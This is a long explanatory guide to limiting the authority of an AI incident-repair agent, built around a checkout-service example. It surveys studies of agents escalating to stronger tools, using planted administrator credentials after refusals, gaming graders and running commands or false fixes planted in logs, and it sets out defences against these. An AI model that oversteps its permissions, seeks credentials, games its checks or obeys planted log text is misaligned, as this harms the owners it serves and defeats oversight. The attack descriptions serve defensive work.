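An agent can also stay within its permissions and still use more authority than it needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone. The higher-privilege tools might use administrator rights, skip a validation step or expose more data than the task requires.

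At step i, let U_i be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out, and p(t) the privilege level of tool t. Choosing a tool t_h is over-privileged if

there is a tool t_ℓ in U_i with p(t_ℓ) < p(t_h).

The weaker tools sometimes return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent has five turns to retry, use another weak tool or switch to a strong one.

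Six of the eleven models needlessly used a stronger tool in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. The strongest models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all stayed below 10%. Claude's overall rate was about 3%, based on the breakdown by type of risk.

Rates were often higher on infrastructure tasks, at 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 7.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yang and colleagues suggest that troubleshooting makes powerful operations look like a legitimate response to failure. The percentages imply only about 56 infrastructure scenarios, so Claude's 7.1% is four cases.

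Harmless errors caused most of GPT-5.2's escalations. It chose a stronger tool first in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying one weak tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. The definition is strict because it counts a switch as needless while a third weak tool remains untried. An engineer whose first two tools had failed during an outage might make the same choice. The pattern matters more to the owner than whether a switch counts as needless, because connections tend to fail during incidents. If the checkout agent's rollback tool times out twice and its grant also includes a general command line, the agent may well use the command line.

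Training agents to refuse harmful requests did not fix their needless use of stronger tools. Choosing the narrower of two permitted tools is a different skill. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse such requests, and it cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's needless use of stronger tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's needless use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

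Instructing models to prefer weaker tools and retry before escalating helped, but less so after repeated errors. Yang and colleagues got better results by training models on examples of careful tool choice, then rewarding them for finishing with weak tools and penalising early escalation. This cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests. Owners who can't retrain a commercial model, which is most of them, can still withhold the stronger tool from the agent.

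### Why harm is not a random draw

Misaligned pursuit of a goal matters more than mistakes in deciding how much authority to grant an agent, because an agent trying to get past an obstacle may look for the permission that removes it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) provides evidence of this from tests of small open models on everyday tasks in nine kinds of database, with an administrator's credential planted in an application table. In 4,032 trials, the agents used least-privilege accounts.

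Agents read and used the credential in 24 of the 4,032 trials (0.6%), but in most trials they never saw it. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. They mostly used it after the database had refused a request, to change the database's structure in a way their own accounts could not. In 288 trials, agents had a task designed to tempt them but never found the credential. In 127 of these, they tried to guess an administrator's account instead, and the database refused every attempt.

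A rough calculation shows why this changes the estimate. Suppose that an agent makes an error in 10% of incidents and that each error falls at random on one of 1,000 permitted operations. The probability that it uses one particular dangerous operation is

0.10 × 1/1,000 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 incidents. On that assumption, a broad grant looks almost safe, because each dangerous permission is one among many. Now suppose that the agent comes across a powerful credential in 10% of incidents and uses it as often as Qwen3.5-9B did. The probability is

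0.10 × 20/70 ≈ 0.029,

or about three times in 100. The 10% figures are invented, and a small model's rate may not apply to a stronger one, but the two assumptions give answers nearly 300 times apart. A powerful credential is also useful against almost any refusal, so adding one to the agent's reach can raise both the severity of an overstep and its probability.

An agent is more likely to change a neighbouring setting by accident than to delete an unrelated database. The owner therefore has some protection against mistakes when the most dangerous operations are only distantly related to the task. This protection is weaker against an agent that searches, as the PocketOS agent did.

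Reducing an agent's permissions can also lead it to search for other credentials, because it will be refused more often. The owner should therefore remove leaked credentials before reducing permissions. A refusal should also come with a permitted next step, such as paging the engineer on duty, so the agent has another way to proceed with the repair.

Agents that appear to defy an instruction may sometimes have forgotten it. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks because of incidents, including some in which the model took unwanted actions without permission to achieve the user's goal. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. During an hour-long infrastructure incident, a limit stated only at the start may therefore lose its effect, while a limit built into the harness or the credential continues to apply.

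Incident-Arena's agents sometimes pursued a passing grade at the expense of the repair. A language model reviewing the records found attempts to do this in every model's runs, including searches for solution files and temporary recoveries passed off as lasting repairs. Reviewer models sometimes disagreed about which runs qualified, so the frequency is uncertain. In one clear case, from an earlier version of a task, an agent exploited a flaw in the environment to run code on the machine that graded it.

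### Adjusting the rates for the checkout agent

The owner cannot apply any of these rates directly. UnderSpecBench used real tools such as git where they fitted in a container, but it simulated kubectl and other cluster tools, so its deployment results come from simulated systems. ToolPrivBench simulated all its tools. In a real cluster, the agent would have more evidence about the right target, but it could also break more.

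UnderSpecBench also let agents act without confirmation, so its rates estimate how often an agent would try to overstep. An approval gate might catch some of those attempts. The rates depend on the mix of instructions too, and only a quarter of them name the target exactly. For an owner whose tools require an exact target, the results for that quarter are a better starting point than the overall rates.

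Most of the models are no longer current, and newer ones may be much better at staying within limits. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether models go beyond the permitted scope when a task is hard or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Astra still made forbidden changes in Incident-Arena, so its result on this test does not carry over to every kind of work.

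Incident-Arena provides the closest available estimates of how often a current model makes forbidden changes while repairing a live service, from roughly 4% of trials for GPT-6 Astra to about 20% for Claude Opus 5. At those rates, a shop with 50 incidents a year would see between two and ten forbidden changes. If the harness offers only fixed operations on the checkout service, those might be an unnecessary restart or a rollback to the wrong version. With the administrator grant, any of them could affect the orders database.

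## Estimate how easily an attacker can steer the agent

The rates for accidental oversteps apply only when nobody is trying to cause one. An attacker looks for the input that leads to the most damaging mistake and can keep trying until something works. To estimate this risk, the owner has to find out which telemetry outsiders can write to and how often agents act on data planted there.

### How an outsider's text reaches the agent

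The delivery note described earlier is only one way an outsider can get text into the shop's logs. Programs usually log the input that made a request fail, so an outsider can also put the text in any request that is bound to fail, such as a login with a username that doesn't exist.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) automated this against operations agents in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations). Their software explores an application's public pages, then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in almost every field it can change. On a demonstration social network, 120 requests put the text in 29 telemetry records. The attacker needed no privileged access and no knowledge of the agent. The failed requests can also trigger the agent. In the tests, an alert fired after more than 100 errors in a minute, so the attacker could choose when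 the agent would start reading.

For the checkout service, an outsider's influence depends on the kind of telemetry.

| Telemetry | What an outsider can control |
|---|---|
| Error logs | The text of usernames, web addresses, delivery notes and the browser's description of itself |
| Traces | The web addresses of requests, and sometimes other fields |
| Metrics | The numbers, by sending many requests or failing ones, but usually no text |
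| Deployment history and settings | Nothing, without staff access |

Cloud providers' audit logs have the same weakness. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, point out that providers record file names and browser descriptions exactly as the client sent them. They recommend separating these client-supplied fields from provider-generated ones before a model reads the logs, though their prototype doesn't do this yet.

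Security firms have shown such attacks on commercial products. In Tenable's *The Trifecta*, researchers put text into a Google Cloud log through the User-Agent header, which identifies the browser. When a user asked Google's Gemini Cloud Assist to explain the log entry, the assistant displayed a link to a phishing page, according to SecurityWeek. The attack targeted the person reading the answer and didn't require the assistant to change anything in the cloud account, so a read-only grant doesn't prevent it.

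In June 2026, the firm Tenet Security disclosed a similar attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. The credential for submitting reports is often public, so Tenet could submit fake ones. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that more than 2,300 organisations were exposed and that AI assistants at over 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Some did so even when told to ignore it, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry has since added a content filter.

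### Commands planted in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measures how often debugging agents run commands they find in logs. The benchmark has 42 test records from five kinds of cloud log. Of these records, 32 contain an attack and ten are harmless. The attacks try to widen permissions, steal data, change settings, create resources or run an attacker's program. Shah tested eight models under three sets of instructions, with five trials per record. The instructions either allowed the agent to investigate and fix issues, told it only to report, or told it to execute any fix it identified.

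The table shows results for the first set unless otherwise noted. Each attack percentage is based on 160 trials, and each percentage for harmless logs is based on 50.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told only to report | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
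| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Telling the agent not to act almost eliminated the attacks for every model except Llama. This helps an owner who wants only a diagnosis, but it won't work for an agent that has to make repairs.

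The last two columns help separate the attacker's influence from a model's general readiness to act. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and in none of the trials on harmless logs, so the planted text probably affected it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often in trials on harmless logs as in attack trials. Some of the harmless records described already completed repairs, and an agent that repeats those repairs is dangerous even without an attacker.

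Sonnet flagged the injection in 71.9% of trials, but detecting an attack did not always prevent harm. Gemini detected that one command would send data to an outside address and removed the address, but still ran the rest, which changed a production setting. The attack's wording also mattered a great deal. GPT-4o resisted a crude attempt to override its instructions in all five trials but followed a command that cited an invented company procedure in all five.

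Among commercial filters, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attacks, Google's Model Armor caught none, and Amazon's filter doesn't inspect the results of tool calls. The filters that missed the attacks in the logs caught the same text when Shah removed the log formatting, so a vendor's detection rate for ordinary prompt injection is weak evidence of how well its filter detects attacks in logs.

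Shah's harness intercepted every command instead of executing it, so these rates measure attempts. The agents also had tools that accepted any cloud or shell command. If the checkout harness offers only rollback, restart and scaling, the agent would have no tool to run most of the planted commands. But the attacks were fixed texts, and a real attacker could tailor them to one model.

Shah ran the tests in April 2026, and there appears to be no published rerun on the models released since. The owner shouldn't treat Sonnet's zero as proof of safety either. With 160 trials, the 95% confidence interval still reaches 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

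1 − (1 − 0.023)^100 ≈ 0.90.

Attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists a text once will probably resist it again. But an attacker can easily try again after a failure, so the owner should consider what many attempts could achieve.

### A false cause with a ready-made fix

A planted command is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. Pasquini and colleagues instead planted a plausible explanation for the errors, along with a repair that would weaken the system. The agent's task stays the same, and the attacker offers it a quicker way to finish.

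The tests of this attack covered three demonstration applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs: adding the attacker's software source, downgrading a program to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. Each of the 36 combinations ran five times. The agents adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. The stronger agent design with the newer model, GPT-4.1, still adopted it in 82.2% of its trials. Ten standard prompt injections, tested on the combination that was easiest to attack, never worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in about half of those trials.

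Agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing. One added the web server's exact version, which was correct and had not been in the planted text. An engineer who checked that detail might have trusted the rest. Human approval is therefore weaker protection if the approver sees only the agent's summary.

The 90% figure probably overstates the risk during a real outage. The applications in the trials had no real faults, so the attacker's errors were the main anomaly for the agent to explain. In the checkout incident, the agent would have to weigh the planted story against a settings change at 14:02. Both models tested are also old. A trial counted as a successful attack if the agent proposed the harmful repair, even if nothing carried it out.

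*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) also supports the finding that false claims are harder to stop than instructions. The researchers built 90 cases in which an attacker plants text to corrupt a task the agent is already doing. In about a third, the agent maintains a software repository. For each case, they wrote attacks that lead to the same harm by different routes, such as giving the agent a new goal or misstating the current situation.

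Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average across five models. A defence that finds and removes suspicious text cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's goal to 2.4%, but false claims about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time. Another defence, which checked each tool call against a policy, only reduced the success rate to 15.4%. The corrupted calls used tools that the task needed, but with a wrong value in one field.

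An attacker can also forge the structure of the data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can misread text planted inside one field as a separate, trusted record, such as a comment from a project's maintainer. Against recent defences, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while forged data succeeded in up to 50%. Ordinary software usually protects against this by escaping the punctuation, but that is unreliable here because a model may still read the escaped marks as real boundaries. The checkout agent could therefore mistake text in a delivery note for an entry from the deployment system.

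### Replacing the outsider's text

Since detection is unreliable, the harness can remove all text that outsiders control, whether or not it looks suspicious. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, a sanitiser that does this in two phases.

Before the agent goes into service, the sanitiser attacks the owner's application with a harmless marker string, then searches all logs, metrics and traces for it. An outsider can write to any field where the marker appears. For each kind of record, a language model then writes a template that identifies those fields. While the agent is working, ordinary software matches each record against the templates and replaces the untrusted values with stable labels such as "User#12".

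The setup produced between 12 and 132 templates per application. With the sanitiser, none of the original attacks succeeded. It also had little effect on ordinary work. Across 12 tasks with three runs each, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the sanitiser and 17 with it. The faults in those tasks were either a wrong network port or a missing database user, so the agent didn't need customers' text. But in the earlier example of email addresses with an apostrophe, the labels would hide the cause.

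These attacks were not designed to get around the sanitiser, and no later study appears to have tested attacks that were. An adaptive attacker would look for a field that the marker never reached, or for input that a template fails to match. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage because the defender can read the source code and the attacker usually can't. They also concede that automatically written templates may be wrong and recommend that a person check them. The checkout team would have to repeat the setup with every release, because a new version may log a field that the old one didn't.

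The sanitiser cleans only telemetry, not the tickets and chat messages the agent also reads. It also can't change the numbers in the telemetry. An attacker who sends thousands of failing requests produces a real rise in errors, which the agent then has to explain.

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes preventing injection when the application writes the record. Programs emit typed facts, such as a deployment changing from ready to degraded, and store free text separately behind a reference. No injection succeeded in 50 trials per configuration, but so few trials cannot rule out a success rate of several per cent. The approach also requires changing how every service reports on itself, so the sanitiser is more practical for existing infrastructure.

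### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the assumption that nobody can yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It says that within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't operate autonomously. It needs supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable way of validating them.

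An agent that repairs incidents tends to need all three. The checkout agent reads logs that contain shoppers' text, works on the production system and rolls back deployments. The scoped-repair and administrator grants both give it all three, so Meta's rule would require supervision for either. The read-only grant gives it only the first two, as long as the agent can't send messages outside the company.

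The owner could instead remove one property. Confining the agent to a test copy removes the sensitive access, but then it can't repair the live service. Sanitising the telemetry removes most of the untrusted input, as long as the templates are complete. Having the agent propose repairs for someone else to carry out removes its power to change things, but makes the outage longer.

The rule is a quick check and doesn't measure risk. It counts restarting one pod and deleting the orders database as the same property. Meta says the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

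### Separate the reader from the actor

The rule applies to each session, which suggests dividing the work. One agent, the reader, sees the logs but has no credential for changing anything. It fills in a form, and a separate actor receives only the form. For the checkout service, the form could have four fields:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Service | One of the shop's services |
| Cause | Recent change, high traffic, hung pod, database fault or unknown |
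| Change responsible | An entry number from the deployment history, or none |
| Proposed action | Roll back that change, restart a pod, add pods, call an engineer or do nothing |

In the checkout incident, the reader would enter the checkout service, a recent change, the entry for 14:02 and a rollback. Ordinary software rejects any form with a value outside the lists. The actor then looks up the last good version in the deployment history and restores it. The form is simple enough that the actor can be a fixed program instead of a language model, and a fixed program can't follow instructions hidden in text.

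This stops most of the attacks described above. The form has no field for a shell command, a new source of software or a broader role, so the reader cannot pass these on even if the attacker deceives it completely. The reader also cannot send customer records to an outsider through the actor. The owner can list every action that a valid form could trigger and look up the worst one in the earlier trace of what the agent could destroy.

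A false diagnosis in the right format still gets through. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested a similar restriction on a model that reviewed security logs. In each test, they planted text in 120 malicious log entries to make the model overlook the attack. On average, the planted text succeeded in 26.6% of cases with a plain prompt. It still succeeded in 11.8% when they marked the log fields as untrusted and restricted the model's output to fixed labels or sentences.

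In one test, planted text that falsely claimed to come from a security administrator made the model label 68% of malicious entries as harmless with a plain prompt and 33% with fixed labels. Marking the fields as untrusted, without restricting the output, reduced this to 15%. Fixed labels limit what the model can write, but it still reads the attacker's text before choosing one. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs and one small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, so the rates may not apply to current models.

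The form therefore remains untrusted, even if it is neatly structured. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends labelling each piece of content with its source and trust level, and keeping that label whenever the content passes to another agent or into memory. It cites tests in which condensing an agent's memories dropped the limits on a source's authority in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. If the checkout reader saves its diagnosis for future incidents without the label, one planted claim could mislead it again months later. Similarly, He and Yu let conclusions drawn from telemetry guide an investigation but not authorise an automated repair.

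The actor should check the form against sources that outsiders can't write to. Before a rollback, it can confirm that the deployment history contains the change, that errors began after it and that the earlier version has no known security hole. Such strict checks can make an agent useless when the values it needs appear only in untrusted text. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a defence called CaMeL required important values to come from trusted fields. It cut successful attacks to 1.3%, but the agents completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence. The checkout rollback is an easier case because the version number comes from the deployment history.

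Even these checks can pass a false diagnosis. An attacker could wait until the shop releases a new version, then send a flood of failing requests. Because the errors began after a real release, the reader may reasonably blame it, and the actor would then undo a good release. A further check could require that payments are failing for established customers as well as for new or anonymous visitors, which makes the attack harder. Rolling back a release that fixes a security flaw should always need a person.

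The attacker may also want the agent to do nothing, for example to prolong an outage or hide a break-in. "Do nothing" is a valid entry on the form and gives the actor no change to check. The alert should therefore stay open, and the harness should call an engineer if failed payments remain above the threshold after ten minutes, regardless of the reader's diagnosis.

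## Issue credentials with a narrow scope and a short life

Even a fixed program needs a credential to carry out a rollback, and companies often issue credentials that allow far more than the job requires. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the earlier finding that 99.8% of GitHub workflows studied had too much privilege. GitHub gives each workflow a temporary token for its repository, and at the time the token could read and write by default. Developers could narrow this access by adding a "permissions" field to the workflow file. Only 900 of the 447,238 workflows had the field, and the study counted the rest as over-privileged.

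The figure therefore shows how many developers kept a default. It doesn't compare what each workflow did with what its token allowed, and some workflows did need to write. The sample favoured workflows that write, because the researchers found repositories through changes and other events created by GitHub's automation account. Developers also had little time to adopt the finer permissions, which GitHub introduced only in 2021.

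In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made the default token read-only for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged. That June, when it announced a tool that recommends minimum permissions, GitHub (2023) said a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need.

The other figure mentioned earlier, that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, does compare the permissions used with those granted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* takes it from a 2023 report by Microsoft, which sells identity-management software. But an unused permission may still be necessary, since a team may go years without restoring a backup and still need to be able to. The more practical lesson for the owner, from the GitHub figures, is that people seldom revisit a credential that works, so it should be narrow from the start.

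### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can act under its own identity or borrow that of the engineer who started it. If it has its own identity, the audit log separates its actions from the engineer's, and the owner can restrict or disable it without locking anyone out. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrow roles may read or change sensitive data beyond what its owner intended. The problem with borrowing an identity is that the agent gets all of the engineer's access, as the tool did in the Kiro disruption.

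A separate identity creates the opposite problem if nobody checks who is asking. A junior engineer who may not roll back the checkout could ask the agent to do it, which would make the agent a confused deputy. The harness should therefore allow a call only if it falls within all three sets of permissions:

P_allowed = P_user ∩ P_agent ∩ P_task.

Suppose a senior engineer who may change any service asks an agent that may repair only the checkout service to diagnose an alert. The agent can read the checkout service's telemetry but can't change anything. If the task is to repair the fault, the agent can also roll back the checkout service. A junior engineer's request for a rollback fails in both cases.

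When an alert, rather than a user, starts the agent, the owner should write down what that kind of alert authorises and use it as P_user. Leaving P_user out would remove a limit on the agent's authority.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends putting broad limits on the role the agent runs under, limits for a single operation on the temporary credentials for that call, and the user's limits in a token that the target service checks. It also recommends a permission boundary, which caps the role's permissions even if someone, including the agent, rewrites the role's policy.

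An agent limited to the permissions that both its role and its task allow can still hold a dangerous pair, such as reading customer records and posting outside the company, because each permission is checked separately. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* addresses this by also forbidding specific combinations.

### Scope and expiry

A narrow permission specifies an operation, a resource and, where it matters, the arguments. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* describes agents that start with no permissions and gives the example of letting one create a ticket in a single project rather than in every project. For the checkout, the operation is a rollback, the resource is the checkout deployment and the argument is the version to restore. Without a limit on the argument, the agent could restore a version with a known security hole.

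Owners usually have to add authorisation for each tool call themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit in which common agent frameworks let developers choose an agent's tools but did not authorise each call by default.

Expiry limits how long anyone who finds a credential can use it. AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. The pipeline token that an engineer printed to a log a year ago would be harmless now if it had expired the same day. Expiry does little to prevent damage while a credential is still valid, as in the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

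Credentials still need to expire even when every call is checked. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each use correctly from keeping privilege low over time, because an agent can keep authority it no longer needs. The checkout agent's credential should be revoked when the incident ends, even if it has minutes left before it expires. Revocation may not take effect at once, since other systems may have cached the credential and requests already sent will finish.

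Short-lived credentials also make every repair depend on the service that issues them. An agent with 15-minute credentials must renew them three times during an hour-long incident. If the outage also affects the issuing service, the agent loses access partway through the repair.

### Keep secrets away from the model

A credential broker is a program that holds the credentials and makes calls for the agent. For example, the agent might ask it to restore version 41 of the checkout. The broker checks the request against the policy, adds the credential, sends the command and returns the result with any secrets removed. A deceived agent can misuse only the operations the broker offers, because the agent never holds a credential that it could copy into a message or use with another tool.

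The credential broker must run where the agent cannot read its files. Koishybayev and colleagues found that GitHub decrypted all the secrets named in a workflow into a folder that every step could read, so a third-party plug-in in one step could take a password the developer had given only to another step.

A broker also concentrates risk. AWS's gateway for agents runs under a single role, which needs enough permission for everything behind it. An owner can reduce the damage from a compromised broker by running separate brokers for reading and for repairs.

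### Give sub-agents less

An agent that hands part of its work to a sub-agent should pass on only the authority that part needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a coding-agent harness that applies this rule. CapScope uses a prediction of what the task needs to set a limit on authority for the whole task, before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. Each handover then specifies the sub-agent's role, its subtask and the requested authority, which must fall within that limit.

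Text planted in a file can't raise the permission ceiling, which is set before the main agent reads the file, but it could still lead that agent to request every permission below the ceiling. The checkout agent could give a sub-agent that summarises logs permission only to read those logs. The checkout agent's own ceiling is harder to set in advance because an alert seldom shows which repair the incident will need, so the ceiling has to cover all the repairs in the grant.

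### A policy for the scoped-repair grant

The table shows the scoped-repair grant as a policy. The limits are examples, and the owner should adjust them based on the service's history.

| Rule | Reason | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept requests only from the checkout agent's identity and the harness's network. | A stolen credential won't work from an attacker's machine. | Cloud policy |
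| Allow reading of checkout metrics, sanitised logs, settings and deployment history, and of the orders database's connection count and limit. | The diagnosis needs these, but not the orders themselves. | Monitoring system |
| Allow changes only while a checkout alert is open. | An agent that someone leaves running can't change a healthy service. | Broker |
| Allow a rollback only to a version that ran successfully in the past 30 days and has no known security hole. | The agent can't restore an insecure or invented version. | Broker |
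| Allow the restart of one pod at a time, up to four an hour. | A series of small actions can't shut the checkout down. | Broker |
| Allow between 12 and 18 pods, if pods × connections per pod is at most 180. | The agent can't scale to zero or use up the database's 200 connections. | Broker |
| End the credential after 15 minutes or when the alert closes, and renew it for at most an hour. | A leaked credential soon becomes useless. | Credential issuer and broker |
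| Forbid reading secrets, changing access rules, running migrations and opening a command line in a pod. | These were the ways to gain more authority in the earlier trace. | Cloud policy and broker |
| Refuse everything else, and record every request. | A forgotten rule causes a visible refusal. | Broker |

The pod rule would have prevented a mistake in the checkout incident. With the faulty settings in place, the broker would have refused to add pods until the agent restored the old limit of 10.

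Requiring an open alert only limits when the agent can act. An alert isn't evidence of a real fault, because an attacker can trigger one with failing requests. The broker also needs protection, because a Kubernetes role that lets it roll back the deployment also lets it swap in another program. The owner can add an admission policy, a separate Kubernetes check that can compare the deployment before and after an edit and reject changes the owner hasn't allowed.

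### Three ways to narrow authority at run time

The policy above stays the same throughout an incident, although the agent needs less access as it learns more about the problem. Once it has found the change at 14:02, for example, it needs to restore only one version. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises the policy as the agent works. As in Conseca, a language model writes rules for tool calls and an ordinary program enforces them, but the model also proposes changes to the rules as results arrive.

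Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ takes effect automatically if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means it allows nothing new. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, makes the comparison. Planted text can deceive the model that writes P′ but not the solver.

The policy an agent starts with affects how often someone has to approve a change. If the checkout agent starts with read access only, letting it roll back a deployment expands its access, so someone has to approve the change. If it starts with the scoped-repair policy, Progent can narrow "any recent version" to the version before 14:02 without approval.

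Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Prompt injections succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions.

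In the runs behind these headline results, every expansion was approved automatically, so they mainly measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies and don't test the guarantee that authority cannot grow without approval. The AgentDojo rate fell to 2.5% with the initial policy and no updates, and to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion.

Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as a false diagnosis that leads to an allowed rollback. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Automatic narrowing of permissions may also let an attacker prolong an outage by getting the model to remove permission for the rollback that the agent needs.

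*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the permissions for a whole plan. It uses the scopes in OAuth, a protocol that lets one application act in a user's account on another. Each scope covers a group of tools, and MiniScope treats scopes that cover more tools as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, an optimisation program finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan. The user approves any permissions not already granted, and MiniScope then acts as the broker.

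Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope, a system that chooses an agent's permissions, on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When language models chose the permissions instead, proprietary models picked the minimum set for 70–83% of requests and open models for 20–34%. MiniScope slowed the agent by only 1–7%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation 18–60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

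These tests measured permissions, delay and effort. MiniScope doesn't protect against harmful calls within a scope the user has granted. It also relies on a plan from an agent that an attacker may have deceived. If the plan includes theft, the smallest set of permissions it needs will still allow the theft, unless the user notices and refuses.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its solution is unique. Suppose one role can restart every service, and another can restart only the checkout but can also read its secrets. Both can restart the checkout, but each has a permission the other lacks. The owner has to choose between them by the damage each could do, not by the number of tools.

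Risk-aware causal gating hides dangerous tools until the agent needs them and has authorization. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe each tool by the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk and any authorization it needs. Software searches for a sequence of tools from the present state to the goal, choosing the lowest value of

Σ cost + λ Σ risk,

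where the risk is 0, 1 or 4 and λ sets how strongly to avoid it. The agent sees only the tools for the next step. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted source confirms the authorization. For the checkout, the rollback tool could appear once the harness had confirmed the 14:02 change in the deployment history.

In tests on seven models, planted instructions triggered the high-risk tool in 25% of trials when software filtered tools by need alone, and in none with the gate. When the attack could forge the authorization, the rate returned to 25%. All seven models scored the same because Iyer and Babu built the benchmark so that filtering by need exposed a dangerous shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks, and every model took it. The result shows that an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, but not how often real attacks would succeed.

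Gating doesn't check the arguments the agent passes to an available tool, so the agent could still restore the wrong version. A badly chosen λ also blocks useful work. At λ = 0.5, half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed. The method also assumes the owner can state each tool's effects in advance. A rollback repairs the checkout only if the diagnosis is right, so the owner can't reliably list "payments work again" as its effect.

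None of these experiments involved an operations agent repairing a live service. There are only three repair operations, so the checkout owner can get most of the protection from the fixed policy and add Progent's narrowing for the version number. Run-time narrowing would help more with an agent that has dozens of tools.

### Put a price on extra authority

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a proposal from October 2026, would let an agent's authority grow and shrink during a task. It has five parts:

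- The baseline is the authority the agent always holds.
- The envelope is the most it can obtain without a change of policy by its owner.
- The ceiling is a set of combinations that it may never have.
- A lease gives it extra authority for a limited time.
- The budget pays for leases and refills gradually. When it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra authority.

For a first request, the price per minute is

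s × Σ w, with s = 1/(1 − φ).

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and the weights are added up across all the extra authority the agent would hold. The proximity φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session would contain. The proposal's example ceiling is the Agents Rule of Two, which forbids combining all three of the properties it lists.

Suppose the checkout agent's baseline lets it read sanitised production telemetry, which gives it access to a sensitive system but no untrusted input. It then requests write access to the checkout deployment. The session would have two of the three properties, so φ = 2/3 and s = 3. The session would use 3 × 3 = 9 units a minute, or 90 for a ten-minute repair. The proposal's worked example has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 a minute.

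If the agent had read raw logs, adding write access would create the forbidden combination, so the issuer would always refuse it. Giving up access to the logs wouldn't help, because their contents would still be in the agent's context. The repair would need a separate session that receives only a checked form, as in the split between reader and actor.

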